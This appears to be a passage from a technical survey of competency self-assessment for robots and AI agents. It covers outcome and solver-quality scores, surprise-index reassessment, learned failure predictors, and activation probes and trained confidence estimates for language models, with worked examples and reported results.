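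The score combines chance with the size of gains and losses, so it is closer to a risk estimate than to a probability of success. Evaluators who care only whether the trip succeeds can replace the margins with the chances of falling on each side of the standard. The ratio in the first example is then 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the score rises to 0.8.

Israelsen and colleagues designed the score partly because an average reward hides rare disasters, but the score still lets large gains make up for them. $U-L$ equals the average outcome minus the standard, so the score is positive whenever the average is above the standard. An evaluator who sets a limit on the chance of a disaster needs to check that chance separately.

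The score also ignores the scale of the outcomes. An even chance of winning or losing 1 scores 0, and so does an even chance of winning or losing 1,000. If no simulated trip falls below the standard, the score is 1, even if the trips barely meet it or a rare disaster happened not to occur in them.

The score depends on the standard. If the evaluator in the first example requires a return of at least 5, the upper margin falls to 3.0, the lower margin rises to 3.4, and the score drops to −0.06. A dispatcher could compute the score for several standards from the same simulated trips.

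Some versions convert the score into words. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot simulates each navigation task 100 times and reports its confidence as "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good". A score of 0.53 counts as "good". Researchers have tested whether such reports help people decide when to rely on a robot.

Israelsen and colleagues tested the outcome score on three maps with the best possible policy, simulating 1,000 trips on each. The standard was 0, so with the rewards above the truck had to arrive within ten steps. On the first map the gang always caught the truck, and the score was −1. The second map had few routes to the destination, and the score was still negative. The third had several escape routes, and the score was positive. Since the policy was the best available each time, the differences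 in score came from the maps.

These results show that the score responds sensibly to difficulty, but using total reward as the outcome creates a problem. A truck that avoids the gang but takes 12 steps to arrive gets −200, so a safe but late delivery counts as a failure. A dispatcher who cares more about safety than speed would need a different outcome or separate scores for safety and speed.

### Comparing the solver with a better one

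A low outcome score can also come from a bad plan. When the solver had not finished improving the policy, every simulated trip on the third map had a negative return and the score fell to −1. The forecast was right for that policy, but a dispatcher might have concluded that the roads were too dangerous when the solver only needed more time.

The second factor compares the truck's solver with a trusted one that can use more time or computing power. Finding the best policy is usually too slow, so the trusted solver only has to find a good one. The comparison uses the total rewards that each solver's policy earns, because solvers may store their policies in very different forms.

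Let $\mu_C$ and $\sigma_C$ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards with the candidate solver on the truck, and $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T$ those with the trusted solver. The Hellinger distance $H$ measures how different two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. For bell curves,

$$H^2=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_C\sigma_T}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_T^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_C-\mu_T)^2}{4(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_T^2)}\right)$$

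The distance does not show which solver is better or whether the difference matters. The score therefore adds a sign and a scale, where $r_H$ and $r_L$ are the highest and lowest rewards seen across many training problems:

$$M=\operatorname{sgn}(\mu_C-\mu_T)\,\sqrt{\frac{|\mu_C-\mu_T|}{r_H-r_L}}\;H,\qquad I_S=\frac{2}{1+e^{-5M}}$$

The paper's printed formulas reverse the sign and divide $M$ by 5, but its text and worked examples require the signs and multiplication shown here. A score of 1 means the two solvers are equally good, a score near 0 means the candidate is much worse, and a score near 2 means it is much better.

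Suppose the trusted solver averages 1,000 and the candidate 600, both with a standard deviation of 500, and rewards in the training problems ranged from −2,000 to 2,000. Then $H$ is 0.28, $M$ is −0.088 and the score is 0.78. The range matters most when each solver's rewards hardly vary. If the candidate always earns almost exactly 2 and the trusted solver almost exactly 1, the distributions do not overlap and $H$ is close to 1. But if rewards in the training problems ranged from −1,000 to 1,000, the difference is trivial and the score is only 1.06.

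The bell curves fit this task's rewards only roughly. The truck either arrives or meets the gang, so its rewards tend to form two separate peaks. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this and give a version of the distance that works with histograms.

Developers run the trusted solver in advance on a set of training maps and simulate its rewards, so that the truck doesn't have to run it for every new map. They then train a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the trusted solver's rewards from features of the map. On the road, the truck simulates its own policy and compares the results with the surrogate's prediction.

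In the experiments, the surrogate consisted of two small neural networks, one to predict the average reward and the other its spread. Israelsen and colleagues trained them on 341 random road networks. The neural networks used only two features, the number of intersections and the chance that the truck goes the intended way. The researchers note that other features, such as the distance to the destination, probably matter too.

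This can distort the score. If the gang starts in an unusually dangerous place, the candidate solver's simulated rewards fall but the surrogate's prediction stays the same, so the solver looks worse than it is.

The first tests simulated both solvers directly, without the surrogate. On a map with 13 intersections, the trusted solver looked nine steps ahead. Solvers that looked six to ten steps ahead did about as well, and those that looked only one to three steps ahead did much worse. On a map with 45 intersections, the trusted solver looked 25 steps ahead, and only solvers that looked 22 or 28 steps ahead matched it. Solvers that looked 7 or 10 steps ahead did badly, although those depths had been enough on the small map.

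Looking further ahead did not always help. On the large map, a solver that looked one step ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the solvers looking further ahead foresaw the gang and hesitated, but could not predict it well enough to find a way past, so they lost points by waiting.

Two further tests used the surrogate. In one, the truck had a 25% or 75% chance of going the intended way, and the trusted solver looked eight steps ahead. A solver that looked three steps ahead was slightly better than the trusted one at 25% and slightly worse at 75%. A solver that looked one step ahead was moderately worse at 25% and much worse at 75%. This pattern makes sense because planning ahead is less useful when the truck often goes the wrong way.

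The closest thing to a test of the scores against outcomes is a plot of the 341 maps, which shows both scores and the result of one delivery for each map. Successes were more common where both scores were high. The plot has no accompanying AUROC or correlation, and the deliveries were run in the same kind of simulation that produced the forecasts. It therefore shows whether the scores summarise the simulation well, but not whether the simulation is accurate.

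### Forecasts from a learned simulator

Designers often cannot specify the probabilities with which a real machine moves from one state to another. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) trained a neural network to predict how a system's state changes after each action. Given only the starting state from the real environment, the network generates many possible sequences of states under the system's policy. The competence estimate is the share of these sequences that succeed.

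The tests used two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and pushing a ball to a target with a jointed arm. The original simulator supplied the "real" outcomes, so the learned simulator's predictions could be wrong. Over 1,000 starting conditions for each task, the average Brier score of the forecasts was 0.145 for the pole and 0.088 for the ball. Always estimating 50% would score 0.25.

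When the researchers added random disturbances to the pole task, a network that predicted only one future did much worse than the network that generated many, with a Brier score of 0.485 compared with 0.175. A single future gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%, so every mistake receives the largest possible penalty.

An evaluator can also use the simulated sequences to estimate the chances of more specific outcomes. For one starting position, the network estimated an 83% chance that the ball would reach the target within 15 seconds and a 4% chance that it would go faster than 0.8 metres per second. The evaluator can change the time limit without training a new network.

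These are better tests than the delivery plot because they compare probabilities with outcomes from outside the model. But the learned simulator was trained on data from the same environments. Acharya and colleagues say that it represents only random variation, not uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, and they leave unfamiliar conditions to future work.

### When the simulator is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a simulation run inside a wrong model repeats the model's mistake. Suppose the gang chases the truck in the model, but fuel prices have risen and the real gang now waits in ambush where escape is difficult. The simulated truck passes these places safely, so the forecast chance of success is too high.

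Running more simulations does not correct a wrong model of the gang. If 80% of 1,000 simulated trips succeed, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. With 10,000 trips, it shrinks to 0.8 points. If ambushes have reduced the real success rate to 50%, the extra trips only make the wrong estimate look more certain. A perfect solver-quality score does not correct the estimate either, because the trusted solver planned with the same wrong model.

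In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) acknowledge that they and their colleagues had studied the outcome and solver scores by assuming that the model described the task perfectly and that the software interpreted the user's intent perfectly. Both scores therefore depend on the quality of the model and of that interpretation, neither of which the framework can yet compute in general.

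A forecast can account for some of the uncertainty about the simulator itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (2022) uses an ensemble of learned simulators, and the range of forecast outcomes widens when their predictions differ. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, combine the two kinds of uncertainty over a whole task, because small errors can grow with each simulated step. They report calibrated outcome estimates on two test problems. But simulators trained on the same data can share a mistake, such as never simulating an ambush, and their forecasts will then be similar but wrong.

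### Reassessing after a surprise

Another reply is to keep checking the model while the system works. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, compare what a robot observes with what its simulator predicted for that moment. If the two differ too much, the robot simulates the rest of the task again:

1. Before the task, the robot simulates it many times and computes an outcome score.
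2. It stores the predicted distribution of each monitored quantity at each time step.
3. During the task, it checks each new observation against the stored prediction.
4. If any observation is too surprising, the robot runs new simulations from its current state, including any obstacles it has found, and reports a new score.

The check uses the surprise index, which adds up the chances of everything that was less likely than the observation $e$:

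$$\text{SI}(e)=\sum_{e':\,P(e')<P(e)}P(e')$$

A low index means a big surprise. Suppose the simulations give a 60% chance of seeing no craters at a certain step, 30% of seeing one, 8% of seeing two and 2% of seeing three. If the robot sees one, the probabilities of the less likely counts add up to 10%, so the index is 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.02. Conlon and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05, so the robot would continue in the first case and reassess in the second.

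The sum becomes impractical for many quantities at once because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, derived a shortcut for predictions that follow a joint bell curve:

$$\text{SI}(y)=P\bigl(\chi^2_m\ge (y-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)\bigr)$$

Here $y$ contains $m$ measured values, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are their predicted mean and covariance, and $\chi^2_m$ is a chi-square variable with $m$ degrees of freedom. The expression on the right is the Mahalanobis measure that familiarity detectors use, but computed from the simulator's prediction instead of the training data. An unusual observation therefore causes no alarm if the simulator predicted it. Ratheesh and colleagues applied the index to a spacecraft that has to stay near a planned orbit.

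Some alarms will be false even if the model is correct. With a threshold of 0.05, a continuous measurement triggers a false alarm in 5% of checks, so 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of at least one. A false alarm uses computing time on a new simulation, but if the model is correct, the new simulation should not make the forecast worse.

### The delivery experiment

Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that delivered supplies across a 50-by-50 grid. It could choose among three destinations. Craters damaged the robot, and hitting too many ended the delivery. Dust zones, usually near craters, made its movements less predictable. The robot could see obstacles up to ten squares away.

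In the static version, the robot knew where all the obstacles were and they stayed there. In the changing version, they moved at step 10 without the robot's knowledge. The researchers compared three ways of choosing a destination, with 100 delivery attempts for each way in each version:

- choosing at random
- choosing the destination with the best outcome score at the start
- choosing by the same score, but with a new assessment and a new choice after each surprise

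In the static version, both uses of the score led to significantly more deliveries than random choice, and they did not differ from each other. In the changing version, the event-triggered method led to significantly more deliveries than random choice (p = 0.0001) and than the single assessment at the start (p < 0.0001). The overall comparison for the changing version gave F(2, 297) = 44.1, so the way of choosing accounted for about 23% of the variation in deliveries.

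A second experiment used one destination and changed the obstacles at steps 10 and 30. In 100 runs the task went from easy to hard and back, and in another 100 from hard to easy and back. The two groups' scores differed at the start and after each change (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). A surprise can therefore raise the estimate as well as lower it.

The delivery results are good evidence that a fresh forecast can improve decisions when a map goes out of date. But the simulator copied the test environment, including its transition probabilities, and was wrong only about the positions of obstacles, which the robot could see and correct. The experiment therefore tested a mild form of the objection that the simulator's model may be wrong.

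### Tests on a real robot

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, tried a harder case. They had a wheeled robot drive over sandbags that its simulator did or did not include, or placed a large box in its way. The robot compared its position with the prediction every second, and the researchers averaged the surprise index over each of 20 runs per condition. They ran similar tests in simulation, with a patch of rough ground and a wall:

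| Condition | Average index in simulation | Average index on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground or sandbags included in the model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground or sandbags missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Path unexpectedly blocked | 0.08 | 0.26 |

In both settings, the index fell when the model was wrong, but it fell much less on the real robot. The index averaged 0.60 with the unexpected sandbags, so many individual checks probably would not have fallen below a threshold of 0.05.

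Each check took about 0.003 seconds, while a new assessment took 46 seconds because it ran a detailed simulator ten times. Raising the threshold led to more assessments and brought the reported scores closer to those from constant reassessment. The threshold had a correlation of −0.75 with error and 0.86 with the amount of computation. Conlon and colleagues measured this error against the robot's own constantly updated forecasts, not against actual failures, so a mistake shared by all the forecasts would not have counted.

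A slow robot can stop for 46 seconds. A car at 105 km/h would travel 1.3 kilometres in that time, so it would need a much faster simulator or a safe way to slow down as soon as the check raises an alarm.

### Surprises the check can miss

The method can react only to quantities it monitors. In the delivery experiment, these were the numbers of craters and dust zones in view. If the simulator predicted four craters beside the route and the robot sees four craters across it, the counts match and the method detects no problem. A weak battery or damaged wheel would also go unnoticed until it changed what the robot could see.

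Testing each quantity separately can miss an unusual combination. Suppose two independent measurements are each 1.8 standard deviations from their predictions. Each has a surprise index of 0.07, above the 0.05 threshold for surprise, but the joint formula of Ratheesh and colleagues gives the pair an index of 0.04, which is below it. The formula can also combine small deviations over several time steps, which would help detect a robot slowly drifting off course.

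When a model's predictions are vague, a robot can stray far from them before it reassesses. In the 2024 threshold tests, the researchers set a minimum spread of about 1 metre for each predicted coordinate to keep an overconfident simulator from causing constant alarms. At a threshold of 0.1, the robot then reassessed only if it was more than 1.6 metres from its predicted position in some direction, in a test area of 4 by 10 metres.

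The alarm comes too late for a new forecast when the first unexpected observation is the failure itself, such as the gang's ambush or a wheel dropping into a hidden crater.

Even a timely alarm does not correct the simulator. The robot with the unexpected sandbags could detect that it was moving strangely, but new simulations would still leave the sandbags out unless the robot could identify them and predict their effect. Conlon and colleagues give the example of a concrete block and a cardboard box of the same size, which a distance sensor may not tell apart although a robot can drive over one more easily than the other. A car might detect an unexpected row of cones and add them to its simulator as small obstacles. If the simulator has no rule that cones can close a lane, the new forecast may still favour driving between them.

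Mistakes about consequences are the hardest to detect. If each crater does twice as much damage as the simulator assumes, the robot's observations can match the forecast at every step, and it can still break down before it arrives. Monitoring the damage would help if the robot has a sensor for it. Otherwise, the error shows up only when someone compares the forecasts with the outcomes of past deliveries, or trains a predictor on the ones that failed.

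## Learning to predict failure from past failures

A model trained on records of past deliveries can learn that trips across many craters tend to end early, even if nobody knows how much damage each crater does. The general recipe has four steps:

1. Record many attempts, including the information that was available before each outcome.
2. Label each attempt as a success or a failure by the evaluator's standard.
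3. Train a model to predict the label from that information.
4. Test the model on attempts outside the training data.

A common choice of model is logistic regression, which turns a list of measurements $x$ into a chance of success:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the loss

$$-\sum_i\bigl[y_i\ln\hat p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\bigr]$$

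where $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The loss is largest when the model gives a high chance of success to an attempt that failed, or a low chance to one that succeeded.

The measurements used to predict failure must be available when the prediction is made. If failed trips stop early, a trip's total length predicts failure very well, but nobody knows that length when the truck sets out.

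Unlike a familiarity score, a predictor trained on outcomes needs failure labels, but it can learn which changes are harmful if its records contain enough failures. Enough failures are hard to collect from a reliable robot, since one that fails once in 100 trips produces only about ten examples in 1,000 trips.

The simplest predictor counts how often a robot has failed on each stretch of its route. The count is no help on a stretch the robot has never used, and it gives no reason to avoid a stretch until the robot has failed there.

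### Learning where a robot's vision fails

Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, designed a predictor that learns from camera images instead of locations, so that it can work in new places. Collisions are too rare to train an image network on them directly. Errors in vision are much more common, and a robot can label them without human help. The method therefore learns about vision errors first:

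1. The robot estimates distances by comparing images from two cameras. During some of the training runs, a depth camera measures the same distances, and the software records an error wherever the two disagree.
2. A network learns to predict which small patches of an image will lead to a wrong distance.
3. A person marks every navigation failure in the training runs. Two more networks learn which error-prone patches tend to appear shortly before a failure. One receives all of these patches in their original positions with the rest of the image blank, and the other receives one patch at a time. The system predicts a failure only if both networks do.
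4. As the robot drives, the system updates the chance of failure for each stretch of its map.

The update uses log odds, $l=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $p_t$ is the chance of failure predicted from the images on trip $t$, and $l_0$ is the value before any trips, then

$$l_t=\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}+l_{t-1}-l_0$$

Suppose the initial chance of failure is 1% and the images from one trip raise the estimate to 70%. If the images from a second trip would also give 70% on their own, the combined estimate is 99.8%, because the formula treats the trips as independent evidence. But both sets of images may show the same puddle from the same angle, in which case 99.8% is too high.

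Rabiee and colleagues tested the method in places that were absent from the training data. In a simulated city, the robot completed 97 of 100 tasks with the method, compared with 83 when it counted past failures at each location. It avoided all but 3 of 78 potential failures, compared with all but 17 when it used counting. A real robot completed all 11 tasks in an indoor maze and all 20 on the floor of a building, compared with 8 and 16 when it used counting. Differences of three or four tasks could be due to chance, so the simulation is the stronger evidence.

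*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) extended the idea to a program that works out a robot's position by tracking points across camera images. If a point belongs to a fixed object, the camera's movement determines where the point should appear in the next image, and any difference from that position is an error. A laser scanner checked the estimated movement during training. The network learned to give less weight to points on reflections, pedestrians and the robot's own shadow, although nobody had listed these as problems.

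On a university campus, the average distance between losses of position rose from 357 to 621 metres. The researchers recorded just over 7 kilometres in all, including the training runs, so these averages are based on at most about 20 and 11 failures. On KITTI, a standard set of driving videos with few difficult scenes, the average position error was the same with and without the network.

### Checking an algorithm's assumptions

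Image networks learn the signs of failure from data. Engineers can also write down the conditions an algorithm needs to work and have software check them. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach, called assumption-alignment tracking. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) tested it on two simulated robots and a real robot arm.

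In one simulation, a robot has to reach its charger within a time limit. Its software makes a map from an overhead camera, plans a path and drives the wheels. Each part relies on assumptions, such as that the camera image has little noise, that obstacles stay still and that the wheels drive straight. A small program called a checker tests each assumption as the robot moves. Other checkers measure the robot's progress, including its average speed and the share of the distance it has covered. The results form a list of numbers that describes the robot's situation at that moment.

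The predictor looks for similar lists in records of past runs. For each similar moment, it takes the ratio of the time the robot actually still needed to the time its plan allowed:

$$\eta=\frac{\text{actual remaining time}}{\text{planned remaining time}}$$

It then multiplies the current plan's remaining time by each ratio and adds the time already used. The estimated chance of success is the share of the resulting arrival times that fall within the limit, with times from closer matches counting for more.

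Suppose the robot has used 40 of its 150 seconds and its plan needs another 60. Three similar moments have ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.5, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These ratios give arrival times of 112, 130 and 190 seconds. The first two are within the limit and their weights add up to 0.8, so the estimated chance of success is 80%. This is a nearest-neighbour method like those that measure familiarity, but it also stores the outcome of each example.

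The number of violated assumptions per unit of time correlated with the time the robot took, at 0.78 to 0.89 depending on the maze. In all three studies, the predictions separated successes from failures well by halfway through the time limit. In the charger task and with the real arm, which sorted nine blocks on a table, the assumption checkers did so early in the task. The progress checkers took longer because they need some progress to measure.

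Writing the checkers is a lot of work. The software that drove the robot to its charger was about 1,100 lines of code, and the self-assessment was more than 2,700. Smaller sets of checkers did nearly as well, since one fault often violates several assumptions. A noisy camera image can also make the wheels seem to malfunction.

Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated agent can depend on too many assumptions to list and check. Progress checkers partly address this objection, because slow progress can reveal a problem that no assumption checker covers. Cao and colleagues later used the method's prediction as a first assessment, which their second model then corrects.

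### Reading a chance of success from a language model's activations

Researchers can train a predictor, called a probe, to predict a language model's failures from its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses linear probes, which give each activation a fixed weight and add up the results. The probes use the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes any of its answer.

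To get labels, the researchers had each model answer maths and programming problems several times and checked the results. They trained a probe for every layer of the model and several positions at the end of the prompt, and kept the combination that did best on validation data. They compared the probes with two predictors that use only the problem's text. One uses the words in the problem, giving more weight to rarer words, and the other uses only the number of words. The table gives a selection of their AUROCs:

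| Model and task | Success rate | Probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths, one answer | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths, one answer | 53% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, low reasoning | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, high reasoning | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

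For GPT-OSS, success means that the most common of five answers is correct, and for programming it means that at least one of five attempts works. The probes usually beat the text features, though length did better for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B. On programming, the probe scored 0.91, but the words alone scored 0.86. This is probably because some kinds of problem are much harder than others for a small model, and a few words are enough to recognise them.

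The AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 when GPT-OSS used more reasoning. This is plausible because the model does most of its reasoning after the probe takes its measurement. But these figures average results from three sets of maths problems, and one set, AIME 2025, has only 30. With high reasoning the model solved 28 of these (93.3%), so a third of the average depends on two failures. The decline also appeared in a larger, more reliable test on about 3,000 competition problems, where the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.58 with low reasoning to 0.40 with high reasoning.

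The same competition problems come with a difficulty score based on how students did. Probes trained to predict that score reached rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for probes trained to predict the models' own success rates. The activations therefore contain clearer information about what is hard for people than about what is hard for the model. Information about human difficulty becomes less useful for predicting the model's failures as the model solves more of the problems that people find hard.

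### Training an agent to estimate its chance of finishing

A probe that takes one reading before the answer is less suited to an agent, because an agent may take dozens of actions and receive new information after each one. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B to output an estimate with every action. The agent did household chores in ALFWorld, played text games in TextWorld and shopped on a simulated website in WebShop.

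Let $c$ be the agent's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the whole attempt will succeed. Let $Y$ be 1 if it does succeed and 0 if it fails. Every step of the attempt earns a reward of

$$r=1-(c-Y)^2$$

The agent does best on average by giving its true chance of success, $p$. With probability $p$ the reward is $1-(1-c)^2$, and otherwise it is $1-c^2$, so the average is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[r]&=p\bigl(1-(1-c)^2\bigr)+(1-p)\bigl(1-c^2\bigr)\\&=1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2\end{aligned}$$

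Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c=p$. If the true chance is 30%, the average reward is 0.79 for an estimate of 30%, 0.70 for an estimate of 0%, and 0.43 for an estimate of 90%. A reward of $1-|c-Y|$ would instead push estimates to the extremes, because its average is highest at $c=0$ whenever the true chance is below 50% and at $c=1$ whenever it is above.

Hathidara added another term to some of the rewards, $0.1\times4c(1-c)$, to keep the estimates away from 0 and 1. With this term, the estimate that earns the most reward on average is $(p+0.2)/1.4$ instead of the true chance of success, $p$. If the true chance is 5%, the agent earns the most by giving 18%. The effect appeared in ALFWorld, where an agent trained with this term gave 16% on average, although only about 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts.

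Hathidara first trained the model on recorded attempts and tested it on others from the same environment. The AUROCs compare every step of the successful attempts with every step of the failed ones:

| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Estimate after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
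| Trained estimate, adjusted for step number and length | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Training clearly helped, but a formula that used only the step number and output length did better in two of the three environments, because failed attempts last longer. In live ALFWorld tests before training, 20% of attempts succeeded, but they accounted for only about 6% of the steps, so failed attempts were about four times as long. Most late steps therefore come from failures, and a score that falls with every step ranks them well.

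An agent's controller knows the step number, so it can legitimately use it to predict failure. But the step number gives no warning at the start, when stopping would save the most effort. The last row of the table shows what remains after removing the part of the estimate that step number and length can predict. The same adjustment left the untrained agent's estimates close to guessing, at 0.48 to 0.53, so training did add something beyond step number and length. The WebShop figures are less certain because that test contained only about 20 successful steps.

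A measure that required no training was about as good as the trained estimates. Before training the model, Hathidara measured how evenly it spread its probabilities over possible next words, where an even spread indicates uncertainty. After the same adjustment, this measure had an AUROC of 0.71 in ALFWorld, better than the trained estimate, 0.59 in TextWorld, worse than the trained estimate, and 0.81 in WebShop, about the same. Training made the measure much worse, though, so a developer cannot simply combine it with the trained estimate.

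The exact form of the reward mattered little for ranking. In WebShop, six versions, including the one based on $|c-Y|$, had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 without any reward for the estimate. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so these results do not show that all six versions give accurate probabilities.

### Separating hard tasks from failing attempts

An agent can also get a good AUROC by recognising which tasks are hard, without being able to tell whether a particular attempt is going wrong. Suppose it succeeds in five of six attempts at an easy task and one of six at a hard task. If it always estimates an 80% chance of success on the easy task and 20% on the hard one, its AUROC over all 12 attempts is 0.83, but its AUROC within each task is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

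Hathidara tested for this by having the agent attempt each of 128 live ALFWorld tasks several times, before and after four versions of the training. Comparing the agent's average estimates across tasks measures whether it recognises hard tasks. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task controls for difficulty, and comparing them at the same step number also controls for length.

| What the AUROC compares | Before training | After training |
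|---|---|---|
| All steps among the first three | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Tasks, using the first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Attempts at the same task and step number, whole attempt | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

All four versions improved the overall AUROC for the first three steps, but none reliably improved the comparisons between attempts at the same task. Those comparisons could have missed a modest effect because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training.

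Most of the gain came from recognising hard tasks sooner. At the first step, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. That could help someone decide which tasks to give the agent, but would not help much in deciding when to interrupt an attempt at a suitable task.

Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but an agent that always gave a 6% chance of success would have had an error near zero, because about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The Brier score for the first three steps is more informative. It fell from 0.23 to between 0.14 and 0.16, compared with about 0.16 for always giving the average success rate of 20%.

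When Hathidara repeated the live training in TextWorld, comparisons between attempts at the same task improved over the first three steps, but the average AUROC afterwards was only about 0.51. An agent trained only to output its estimates in the right format reached 0.52, so the reward for accurate estimates may not have caused the improvement.

### New places and new kinds of failure

Every predictor in this section learned from particular kinds of failure, and an unfamiliar situation may cause other kinds. Prediction is easier when the place is new but the hazards are familiar. Rabiee and colleagues tested their predictor in the simulated city absent from its training data. It correctly predicted more than 70% of each of two kinds of failure: those that ended a task and those from which the robot could recover with help. Most of its errors came from hazards that looked very different from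 those in the training data.

They also trained a single network to predict navigation failures directly from whole images. It did about as well as their method in the training city but much worse in the new one. With so few failures to learn from, the network probably picked up details of the training city unrelated to the failures. Blanking out everything except the error-prone patches removes most of those details.

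Rabiee and Biswas compared a learned error predictor directly with network disagreement in a new environment. They trained a network to estimate distances in a simulated city, and a smaller one to predict where those distances would be wrong by more than a metre. They then tested both in a simulated residential neighbourhood. The recall figures appear to be averages over errors and correct distances, since methods that predicted almost no errors still scored 50%:

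| Method | Recall in the city | Recall in the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Learned error predictor | 87% | 82% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 85% | 83% |
| Dropout with three samples | 80% | 81% |
| Ensemble without tuning on known errors | 57% | 50% |

The learned predictor lost its small lead in the neighbourhood, although its probabilities still fitted the errors best by another measure, the log-likelihood. It also took 17 milliseconds per image instead of 245. The last row shows how much the ensemble also depended on labels, since disagreement between its networks was useful only after the researchers used known errors to set its scale.

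New kinds of failure are harder to predict. Cao and colleagues trained their charger predictor on two mazes and tested it on two others, but they used the same kinds of faults in all four, such as a noisy camera or a wheel that pulls to one side. In a further test, they damaged a wheel so badly that the robot drove in circles, with drift at least twice as strong as any in the training data. The checkers detected the problem immediately, but the predictor still estimated a high chance of success for a long time. The closest examples in its training data were probably runs with mild drift, in which the robot had reached the charger.

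In another test, a person moved each block just as the robot arm reached for it. This situation was new to the predictor, and the checker for moving objects did not work properly. Using only the assumption checkers, the predictor gave a high chance of success for the full minute of interference. With the progress checkers included, it predicted failure after 30 to 40 seconds because the robot was making no progress.

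Probes for language models have a similar problem. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But Lugoloobi and colleagues report that these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.6 to 0.7 on school-level maths problems. They did not test whether their own probes carry over from maths to programming.

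*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) suggests why probes may fail on a new type of task. It finds that the activation patterns that separate right from wrong answers are nearly orthogonal for different types of task. A probe trained on one type gives scores that are almost unrelated to correctness on another, and it can even do worse than guessing. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) tested probes on measures of how much a model's layers differ from one another. Two probes trained on data from different sources sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders.

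Simpler probes and better training labels can improve error prediction. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) reduced the number of activations a probe could use from 2,560 to 250. On held-out questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.69 for medicine and from 0.76 to 0.81 for reading comprehension. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) changed the training labels so that probes could rely less on features of an answer unrelated to its correctness. These probes did better than ordinary ones in five of six tests on new data, but on familiar data ordinary probes did as well or better for two of the three models. A developer who tested only on familiar data could therefore choose a probe that does worse on new data.

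Hathidara's agents trained separately for each environment, so the results do not show whether an agent trained on household chores could predict its own failures when shopping.

Developers can also widen the range of failures in the training data. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) altered records of successful robot runs to create a large set of artificial failures. They then trained a model on these to check a robot's plans and whether each step has worked. The model outperformed earlier methods on three sets of real robot data it had not trained on. But it mainly detects failures rather than predicting them, and the artificial failures include only the kinds the researchers thought to create. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) proposes monitors that keep learning after deployment, so they could learn new kinds of failure once these have happened.

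Another option is to combine signals that respond to different problems. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) tested two such signals on robots that turn images and instructions into movements. One worked well when an unfamiliar situation made the robot jerk, and the other worked well when the robot repeated the same action in a loop. Only the combination was reliable across tasks.

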